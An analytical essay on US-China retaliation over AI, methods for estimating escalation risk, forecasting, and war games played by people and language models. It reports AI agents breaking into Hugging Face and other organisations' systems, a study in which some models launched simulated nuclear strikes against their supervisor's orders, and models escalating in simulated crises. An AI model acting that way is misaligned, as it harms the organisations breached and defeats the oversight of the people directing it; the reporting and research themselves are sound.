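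The October case is much less clear. On the 16th, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of restricted exports. Developers would need a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their largest or best models. Foreign customers could still use the models through apps and websites, and the controls would not cover models already published. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and was not targeting any particular country, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

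The proposal came after the July threats and the September advisory but three days before the sanctions over Google's secrets, so it can't be a response to the sanctions. It followed the advisory by five weeks, but that is weak evidence of a link, because almost anything Beijing did in 2026 would have come soon after some American act. China's commerce ministry complains that the Federal Communications Commission alone introduced more than 20 measures against China in the 13 months after the two presidents met in Busan in October 2025, an average of at least one every three weeks.

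There is a precedent for retaliation. In 2020 China added algorithms to the same catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. But China updates the catalogue regularly, and 17 of the proposed additions concern solar power and biomedicine. China also had a domestic reason to act. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed. The new rules would require a licence for such a sale (ChinaTalk, 2026).

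The stated safety reason doesn't fit the proposal very well, because the proposal exempts published weights, which a criminal can misuse as easily as secret ones. The exemption makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep unpublished technology in China. That seems the most likely motive on the evidence so far, with leverage over foreign buyers as an added benefit.

Several findings would make it more likely that the controls were retaliation. Drafts might show that officials started work on them only after the July accusation. The ministry might refuse licences for American buyers but grant them to others who want the same technology for the same purpose. Beijing might offer to drop the controls in return for relief from American sanctions. That would be strong evidence but not proof, since a government can trade away a safety rule it sincerely believes in.

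A second October proposal looks more like a response. On the 20th the commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" over the sanctions on the five entities (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). Six days later it published draft rules that would let it ban foreign companies from trading with or investing in China if they had infringed Chinese trade secrets in ways that threatened national interests. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that the rules resemble the American law behind the sanctions. Unlike that law, they would let China act before any harm had occurred. The ministry probably needed more than a week to write them, so the sanctions may explain the timing better than the content. The draft didn't punish any American company, but the rules would make future retaliation easier.

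### The suspensions of November

China eased tensions twice in November by keeping earlier retaliatory measures suspended. On November 9, it extended for two months the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities it had listed in April 2025. It said the extension carried out an agreement from trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

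The second extension is better evidence of restraint. It keeps the ban on selling gallium and other minerals to American buyers suspended until 27 January 2027, and it came a week after the ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Beijing had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier American chip controls.

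Both steps are modest de-escalation. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had not eliminated its system of controls (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Exporters still need licences and still may not sell the minerals to the American military. The new date falls close to 10 January, when the wider trade truce ends, so Beijing can reconsider everything at once.

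### How companies respond to each other

A company that objects to what a rival does with its technology can block accounts, end the rival's access, go to court or ask its government for help.

A company can block accounts quickly and without anyone's permission. Safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic have helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model and have slowed Moonshot, according to unnamed people quoted by The Business Times. These safeguards defend the models from copying, but they also hold back competitors. Moonshot reportedly responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead, which is evasion rather than retaliation.

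In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing, since its own models remained available to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for comparisons and safety tests.

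Anthropic's move was both defensive and competitive, because it enforced a rule against the company that had the most to gain from breaking it. OpenAI complained but didn't cut Anthropic off in return. The exception for testing probably helped prevent retaliation, because it let OpenAI keep the use it had publicly defended.

OpenAI made a similar decision a year later. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), it announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor makes a popular coding tool, and SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, so the purchase made Cursor part of a competitor. A supplier in OpenAI's position may have a defensive concern that a rival will learn from how its models work inside the tool. But the competitive motive looks stronger here than in Anthropic's case, because a change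 of owner prompted OpenAI's decision, whereas Anthropic acted over a breach of its terms. OpenAI gave nearly eleven weeks' notice, which left time to negotiate. It isn't clear whether SpaceX retaliated in a similar way.

Litigation is slower, and a company that sues for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets needs a court that can enforce its judgment. A Chinese developer with no property in the United States could ignore an American judgment. Even the criminal case against Ding, who could be tried in San Francisco, took from 2024 to January 2026 to reach a conviction. A judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges, which were the most serious, and sentenced him to a year in prison. Moonshot released three major models between July 2025 and July 2026, so a court might rule on a copied model only after its developer had replaced it.

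Stopping a voluntary supply usually breaks no legal duty. When a state does it, lawyers call it retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Sanctions and export controls can do far more damage than closing an account, so an appeal to government may be the only way for an American company to seriously harm a foreign one. But a company that asks for these measures can't decide how severe they will be or when they will end.

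### Why the victims of AI agents didn't hit back

Companies' AI agents also entered other organisations' systems in 2026, though the companies hadn't intended it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and agents got into an Australian government portal. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

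These intrusions led to disclosure, inquiries and legal steps, but no victim is publicly known to have attacked back. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into. OpenAI published a technical report, the research group METR investigated the agents' behaviour, and the US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

Hugging Face may have held back partly because it did not know whom to attack. It disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. By the time the culprit was known, OpenAI was already containing the agents, so a counter-attack would have stopped little. It would also have exposed Hugging Face to prosecution, because many countries forbid private counter-hacking. A developer that admits an accident can also supply records and help with repairs, which helps the victim more than damaging the developer's servers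 would.

Conditions were also unusually favourable, because American courts and regulators had power over OpenAI and Australia is a close ally of the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. A Chinese ministry that found American AI agents in its network would trust American regulators less.

### What makes these exchanges stop or grow

Washington and Beijing show restraint mainly because each depends on the other. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China, in turn, needs foreign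 computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027.

Each side can therefore hurt the other badly, but using this power also weakens that power. American officials have urged other countries to find new sources of minerals. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says Beijing's priority is to stop relying on the United States within two to three years. If both succeed, each will have less to lose from the next round of retaliation.

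A government can stop retaliating more easily if its measures are easy to reverse. It can grant a licence or suspend a ban without anyone admitting a mistake, but it can't undo a rival's copying of a model. Temporary arrangements have to be renewed, though, and the two sides may remember the original deal differently. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* explains that the White House described the 2025 truce as the "de facto removal" of China's mineral controls, but the formal Chinese document only suspended the ban for a year. The two governments also disagree about the chip rule. Washington sees it as making an old restriction effective, while Beijing sees it as a new restriction that breaks the leaders' understanding, so they disagree about which of them is the provoker.

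When governments join a dispute between companies, they can bring in unrelated goods and industries. Anthropic could only close Moonshot's accounts, but the US and Chinese governments could threaten sanctions, tariffs and restrictions on minerals. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Five days later China imposed export controls on advanced robots, citing national security, and within hours the United States warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. It is unclear whether any of these steps was a response to another. China's commerce ministry called the country's own laws defensive.

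This wider range of tools can also help settle a dispute. Beijing, unlike Moonshot, can offer gallium in exchange for chips. The two presidents' personal relationship also gives officials a reason to limit the damage. At their November summit, Xi said that disagreements without an immediate solution should be managed so that conflicts don't escalate (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). MiraclePlus is in a weaker position because candid communication will get its sanctions lifted only if the American government agrees.

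## Estimating the chance of escalation from records and expert judgement

Washington's chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later China restricted exports of advanced robots. If China would have done so anyway, the chip rule did not cause the restrictions. To judge how much such a rule would change a rival's behaviour, an official needs to estimate what the rival would probably do with the rule and without it.

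### The difference an act makes

The number that matters for the decision is

(chance of a harmful response if the government acts) − (chance of the same harm if it doesn't)

Suppose a state is considering sabotaging a rival's training run. It believes the rival has a 30 per cent chance of attacking its networks within a year if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. Sabotage then adds 10 percentage points, and an adviser who reports only the 30 per cent makes it look three times as dangerous as it is. For the same reason, the probability of retaliation in the strike rule should leave out attacks that would have happened anyway. Moral judgements about provocation also depend on how much an action raises the chance of attack.

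Historical records are more useful for estimating the chance that an act will draw a response than for estimating the chance of the same harm without the act. A historian can list past raids or sanctions and count how many drew retaliation, but nobody can observe what the rival would have done without them. Years without raids or sanctions are a poor comparison, because governments tend to raid and sanction each other when relations are already bad and an attack is more likely anyway.

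Governments also avoid the acts they expect to go worst, so those acts do not appear in the records. Suppose governments consider 100 strikes, 60 with a 5 per cent chance of retaliation each and 40 with a 50 per cent chance each. They carry out all 60 of the safer strikes but only four of the dangerous ones. A historian would find 64 strikes and about five retaliations, a rate of about 8 per cent, although the average chance across all 100 was 23 per cent. A government that applied the 8 per cent rate to a strike its predecessors had rejected would badly underestimate the danger.

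Some forecasters directly estimate how much an event would add to the risk of catastrophe. McGuire and Ottinger estimate in *Formosa* that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a man-made catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, mostly through nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) instead compares two scenarios. Its median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe on that scale a 1 per cent chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Rapid progress may not cause the whole four-point gap, because governments might also be racing each other in a world where AI advances quickly, and a race has its own dangers. The institute claims only to have partly identified the added risk.

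### Multiplying the steps to a wider war

An analyst can also estimate the chance of a response from the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. In the test case of the secretly sabotaged run, the victim has to detect the sabotage, trace it to the right state, interpret it as hostile and respond with force, and the fighting then has to spread. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

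| Step | Estimate | If every step is 1.25 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| The victim detects the sabotage | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It identifies the state responsible | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| It reads the act as hostile | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| It answers with force | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The fighting grows into a wider war | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| All five happen | about 0.7% | about 2.1% |

Most of the changes are small enough that two competent analysts could easily disagree by that much. Together they triple the result, because 1.25 to the fifth power is about 3. The chain also covers only one route to war. The victim might blame the wrong state or mistake a fault in its own software for sabotage, and leaving out such routes makes the total too low.

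Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If analysts instead estimate each step separately, as an average over all circumstances, the result can be too low. Suppose the two states are equally likely to be on calm terms or in a crisis. In calm times, the probability is 0.3 that the victim reads the sabotage as hostile, 0.05 that it then answers with force, and 0.02 that a wider war follows. In a crisis, the figures are 0.9, 0.35 and 0.18. The averages are the 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 in the table. But the chance of a wider war is about 0.02 per cent in calm times and 3.2 per cent in a crisis, which averages 1.6 per cent, more than twice the original answer. Nearly all the danger comes from crises, because each of the last three steps is more likely then.

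The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) calculates risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and notes that AI may affect all three at once. AI can make attackers more capable, make systems harder to understand and leave less time to respond. If each factor rose by a quarter, the risk would nearly double.

### Base rates and a count of zero

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an event has followed in comparable past cases. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes how professional forecasters estimated the chance of Chinese military action in disputed territory. The forecasters took a base rate from China's past border clashes and territorial wars, then adjusted it for recent events.

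No state is known to have sabotaged a rival's bid for superintelligence, so a government considering it has to estimate the chance of escalation from other kinds of cases. The estimate depends on which cases it picks. A paper from OpenAI suggests that the closest historical parallel to AI may be the early Cold War, which it says had "harrowing close calls". An official who compared AI sabotage with industrial espionage would reach a lower estimate.

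The United States and the Soviet Union fought no direct war in the 45 years after 1945, but the risk was not necessarily zero. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk. If an event has not happened in n trials, its chance per trial is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Counting each year as a trial, the limit is 3/45, or about 6.7 per cent a year. If the annual risk had been that high, the chance of 45 years without such a war would have been slightly less than 5 per cent.

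Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, so zero wars in 45 years becomes 1/47, or about 2.1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in the next decade is nearly one in five. The rule assumes that every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible before looking at the record, which is hard to believe of great-power war. Another common method adds half an event and one trial, which gives 0.5/46, or about 1.1 per cent, so with this little data a different starting assumption can halve the estimate.

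The count of zero depends on how "great power" is defined. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950. If an analyst counts China as a great power then, the record contains one war, and Laplace's rule gives 2/47, or about 4.3 per cent.

### How smaller wars might draw in great powers

A count of zero can come from low danger or from high danger that people managed well. This distinction is central to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August. They ask whether smaller wars could matter nearly as much as direct confrontations between great powers as a source of catastrophe once AI is more capable. By smaller wars they mean civil and proxy wars, and conflicts that involve lesser powers or armed groups. One of their two models follows such a war step by step:

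rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share of those pressures that someone defuses)

Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into their formula. With invented values of two new wars a year, shares of 0.2 and 0.25, and a 95 per cent success rate in defusing the pressure, the risk of a great-power war is 0.5 per cent a year. The success rate matters most. If it falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the risk doubles, whereas raising the share for great-power involvement from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the risk by a quarter. The paper describes the result as the chance of a great-power war given a smaller one, but it is an annual figure because the formula includes the yearly rate of smaller wars.

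The South China Sea is their most pressing example. Chinese ships have pressured Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, and a clash there could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines.

The other model covers indirect effects, such as loss of trust or a new arms race:

instability multiplier × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

A multiplier of 1 means that smaller wars do not change the risk. If great-power crises alone produced a risk of 1 per cent a year, a multiplier of 1.2 would raise it to 1.2 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues take the rates of crises and of war after a crisis as given and judge only whether the multiplier is rising or falling. One of their examples is the war in Ukraine. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange lessons from the battlefield there, and other countries have responded to the fighting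 by spending more on autonomous weapons.

Their ratings of how AI will change each input, as it becomes more capable, are in words.

| Input | Expected change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of smaller wars | Somewhat likely to rise | Cheap drones give weaker states and armed groups more reach; surveillance tools may keep aggressive dictators in power |
| Great-power involvement | Likely to rise | AI makes it cheaper to support a proxy and easier to deny |
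| Pressure to escalate | Likely to rise | Autonomous weapons may hit the wrong target; events may outpace diplomacy |
| Ability to defuse it | Somewhat likely to get worse | Disinformation interferes with communication in a crisis |
| Instability multiplier | Likely to rise through politics, somewhat likely through an arms race | Deepfakes make it harder to verify claims; rivals copy weapons that have worked in battle |

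These ratings cover the direction of each change, not its size, so "likely to rise" could mean a very small rise. Kempkey and colleagues generally rate the near-term changes one step lower. They also warn that the whole analysis depends on capable AI reaching lesser powers and armed groups, which could take longer than they assume.

Some analysts argue that the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War reflects successful, "and sometimes barely successful", management of constant danger. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. During a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one missile crew was physically able to launch its weapons without authorisation. In Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway in 41.4 per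 cent.

The Malmstrom case is the best evidence of a narrow escape. The false alarms show that operators had a lot to check, but they may not show that many alarms came close to causing a launch. Huth's cases show that escalation against allies was common, which fits the claim that other safeguards prevented a superpower war. Kempkey and colleagues credit direct communication between the superpowers, hours rather than seconds to decide, some distance between patrons and their proxies, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. If AI weakens these safeguards, forecasters shouldn't expect the old rate to continue. AI could also strengthen some of them, for example by improving early warning.

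The inputs may also offset each other. From 2014 to 2022, Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine partly to avoid a direct confrontation, so a great power can become more involved while taking more care to avoid escalation. An analyst who multiplied involvement by the chance of escalation as if they were unrelated would then overestimate the risk. Kempkey and colleagues also warn against counting the spread of AI capabilities twice, because it appears both here and in their separate model of terrorism, which multiplies the rate of attempts by their success rate and severity. They consider smaller wars likely to increase the expected harm from terrorism, but think the link between such wars and a loss of control over AI is too speculative to model.

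The paper concludes that the evidence gives little support to the usual assumption that smaller wars matter much less than great-power confrontations. This conclusion is modest and the paper supports it. However, the paper does not estimate the risk from great-power confrontations, so it cannot show that the two risks are within a factor of ten of each other, which is the standard it set out to consider.

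### What practitioners and forecasters expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent had worked for the US government or still did. Asked how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 54 per cent said it would increase the risk, 7 per cent said it would reduce it and 27 per cent were unsure. Another 12 per cent chose "other", mostly because they thought the effect would depend on how countries used AI and which had the advantage.

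The 54 per cent is the share of respondents who expected the risk of conflict to rise, not a probability of conflict, and it does not show how large a rise they expected. Respondents were much less sure what kind of conflict to expect. When asked how AI would reshape conflict, 32 per cent were unsure, 23 per cent expected new great-power conflict, 19 per cent expected more frequent regional conflicts and 15 per cent expected no significant change.

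Respondents most often named misuse of AI by adversaries, for example in biological or cyber weapons, as a threat to American security, with 72 per cent putting it in their top three. On military uses of AI, 62 per cent ranked operations speeding up beyond human command among their top three concerns. Of the 42 people who answered the optional nuclear questions, 62 per cent put faulty or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings in their top three risks. Written answers showed more fear of accidental nuclear use than of a deliberate strike.

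The institute recruited respondents through professional networks, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. All of them were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The survey closed just before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems, so the answers don't reflect what practitioners learned from that case.

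Forecasting panels ask for probabilities, which makes their answers easier to use in a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", the best predictors in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments (Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026) describes his work). The institute asked how likely AI was, before the end of 2050, to drive an event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, followed by military systems. The question covers accidents as well as attacks, so the answers are not estimates of the chance of retaliation.

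Other panels have forecast particular attacks. The estimates by Wehsener and colleagues below come from a professional team at the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2022. The others are December 2025 consensus forecasts from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Estonia, Latvia, and/or Lithuania before 1 April 2027?* and its *Forecasted Questions*.

| Event | Estimate | Period ends | Source |
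|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese troops enter foreign or disputed territory and at least five people die in the fighting | 27% | January 2028 | Wehsener and colleagues |
| An air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces causes military casualties | 19% | January 2028 | Wehsener and colleagues |
| A Russian government cyberattack on energy or transport in a NATO country causes physical damage or casualties | 6% | April 2027 | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
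| China invades, blockades or attacks Taiwan's main island | 1% | June 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative |

Only the period covered by the Taiwan question has ended, apparently without an attack. None of the four questions is about whether an AI-related act would cause the violence, so they are at most a starting point. The chance of a Russian cyberattack, for example, gives some indication of how often such attacks happen without any new provocation over AI.

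Small differences in wording can decide whether a forecast counts as right. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count, because both models were already public. Wording can also change what a number means. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the same panel, noticed that one question asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each scenario for AI progress. Someone who expected 30 per cent of them to choose slow progress should answer 30 per cent, even if they gave that scenario a different chance.

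### Why it is hard to tell a good forecast from a bad one

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives retaliation a 20 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The measure becomes useful only when a forecaster has answered many questions.

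It takes a very large number of forecasts to test how well someone predicts rare events. Suppose 20 possible attacks each have a 2 per cent chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 2 per cent each time, and another says 0.5 per cent. There is about a 67 per cent chance that no attack happens, and then the forecaster who understated the danger fourfold gets the better score. Even over thousands of questions, their average Brier scores, where lower is better, would be about 0.0196 and 0.0198. A good record on questions about elections or prices therefore doesn't prove that someone can tell a 2 per cent chance of war from a 0.5 per cent chance.

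A second problem is that some events stay secret. Wehsener and colleagues report that one forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028, but only a 35 per cent chance that the public would learn of it if it happened, so the forecast for a publicly confirmed event was about 21 per cent. The same would apply to secret sabotage, which a victim might never notice or admit. Even a known event can be hard to classify. The forecasters argued at length about the 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley, because it was unclear from public reports whether China had crossed the line of control.

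Forecasts of how much an act changes the chance of retaliation are even harder to score. A forecaster can estimate that chance with and without a new sanction, but the government will either impose the sanction or not, so only one estimate can be checked against what happens. War games let officials try both choices, but with players standing in for the real leaders.

Forecasts can be useful even if they have no reliable score. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that recording forecasts could focus a debate on what people disagree about and make surprises harder to overlook afterwards. If an official wrote down a 5 per cent chance that China would retaliate, and it did, the official would find it harder to claim to have expected it.

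### When a published forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a respected panel publishes a forecast that China is 40 per cent likely to cut off mineral exports if the United States tightens its chip rules again. The United States then drops its plan to tighten them, and the exports continue. The forecast may have prevented the cutoff, but critics can call it a false alarm. Nobody can score the forecast, because the United States never tightened the rules.

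China could also use the forecast as a threat. Its officials could quote the 40 per cent without promising to act, and they would have a reason to raise the number by briefing journalists or, if it came from a betting market, by placing bets. A forecast could even make retaliation more likely. If the Chinese public came to expect retaliation, leaders who did nothing might look weak, much as leaders do in the experiments by Dafoe and colleagues when they invoke a provocation and fail to act on it.

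A low number carries the opposite risk. If the panel had said 5 per cent, Washington might have gone ahead, and Beijing might have retaliated partly to show that it should be taken more seriously next time. Officials could avoid these effects by collecting confidential forecasts of what would happen if they acted and if they did not, and publishing them once the consequences were clear. But outsiders could not then challenge the estimates while the government could still change its mind.

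## War games played by people and by language models

War games can supply some of the evidence that history lacks, because players can try choices that a government never made. The players used to be people, but researchers now also use language models, which can play hundreds of games in the time a team of officers needs for one.

### How a war game is built

Researchers run an analytic war game to learn something rather than to train the players. They write a crisis scenario, assign roles, and list the moves players may make. An umpire decides what happens after each move. The researchers then code the moves, which means rating each one on a scale of severity so that they can compare games.

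In the test case of the secretly sabotaged run, the players could be ministers of the state that has just traced the damage to its rival. They might choose between a protest, sanctions, retaliatory sabotage and a missile strike, which a researcher could code from 1 to 4. The umpire would then announce the rival's reaction.

Playing this game once shows only that a response is possible, so researchers need many teams to see how much responses vary. They learn most by changing one fact and keeping everything else the same. For example, they might randomly assign half the teams to read that the sabotage ruined a model, and the other half to read that it also started a fire that killed two technicians. If the second group retaliates more forcefully, the deaths are probably the reason.

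### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used this design to test whether the loss of a machine provokes a weaker response than the loss of people. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, while the other three read that it was a plane with a crew of four, all of whom died.

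None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three teams with a crewed plane did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance of random assignment giving exactly those three teams the crewed plane is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

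Notes of the discussions give some idea of the reasons. All three teams that lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again, and two also wanted to punish it. None of the drone teams expressed either wish. Six of the seven teams worried about unwanted escalation, but two of those six still recommended strikes.

The teams responded to a script instead of an opposing team. Lin-Greenberg preferred this because an umpire who decides between two teams can bias the result. But each game stopped at the American response, so it couldn't show whether Katunia would have retaliated in turn.

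Some real events fit the result. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019 the United States answered Iran's destruction of a $130 million drone with a cyberattack, and Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". These cases differ in other ways too, but most war games have less real-world evidence to support them. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers also supported the result.

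Weaker responses to each incident don't guarantee less fighting overall. In a later talk, summarised in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations. If drones halved the chance that an incident led to strikes but tripled the number of incidents, the number of strikes would rise by 50%.

The drone games suggest that an attack on an empty data centre might provoke less retaliation than one that killed engineers. This would support the MAIM proposal to build data centres far from cities. But the Predator drone in the scenario costs about $4 million, while a frontier data centre costs billions, so the victim might retaliate for the financial loss alone.

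### Human experts and an AI weapon

A larger game tested whether the quality of an AI weapon affects how people handle a crisis. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. Each team read that a new AI-enabled weapon had high or low accuracy and that its crew had much or little training. In the second part, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. Teams then learned that China wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

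China's attitude affected the players' choices, but accuracy and training had no detectable effect. With only 48 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a fairly large effect. For example, if 24 teams received each version, and half of one group but three-quarters of the other chose a given move, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about half the time. The game is therefore better evidence that players cared about China's intentions than that they ignored the weapon's quality.

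### Early simulations with language models

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote a whole team's discussion and then chose the team's moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. That number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were closer than GPT-3.5 to the human players in what affected their choices. Like the humans, they responded to China's attitude and showed no effect of accuracy or training, while GPT-3.5 also responded to training. A model can therefore match how often people choose each move and still respond to different factors.

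All three models were more likely than the human teams to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive than people. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for automated targeting. The players that the models simulated hardly argued, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing these players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. A simulation that responds so little to its players' personalities cannot show how a crisis would change if a reckless leader replaced a cautious one.

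In the other well-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Among the sources used here, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design most fully. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions, and another language model acted as umpire. The researchers scored actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear attack therefore offsets 30 peace initiatives, so a few extreme moves can dominate an average.

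Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated overall. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers.

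Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes a much more detailed simulation. Each game had two invented nuclear powers, each led by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

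On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions are an updated version of Kahn's ladder. Payne gave them values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Between these are all-out conventional war (100), moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and a limited nuclear strike on a military target (450). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. At nuclear levels, the software occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

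Nine games had a limit of 40 turns but no deadline in the scenario. They were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns and covered a race for minerals, a military standoff, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

GPT-5.2's play changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its highest level in each game was 175 over six open-ended appearances and 900 over eight with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions.

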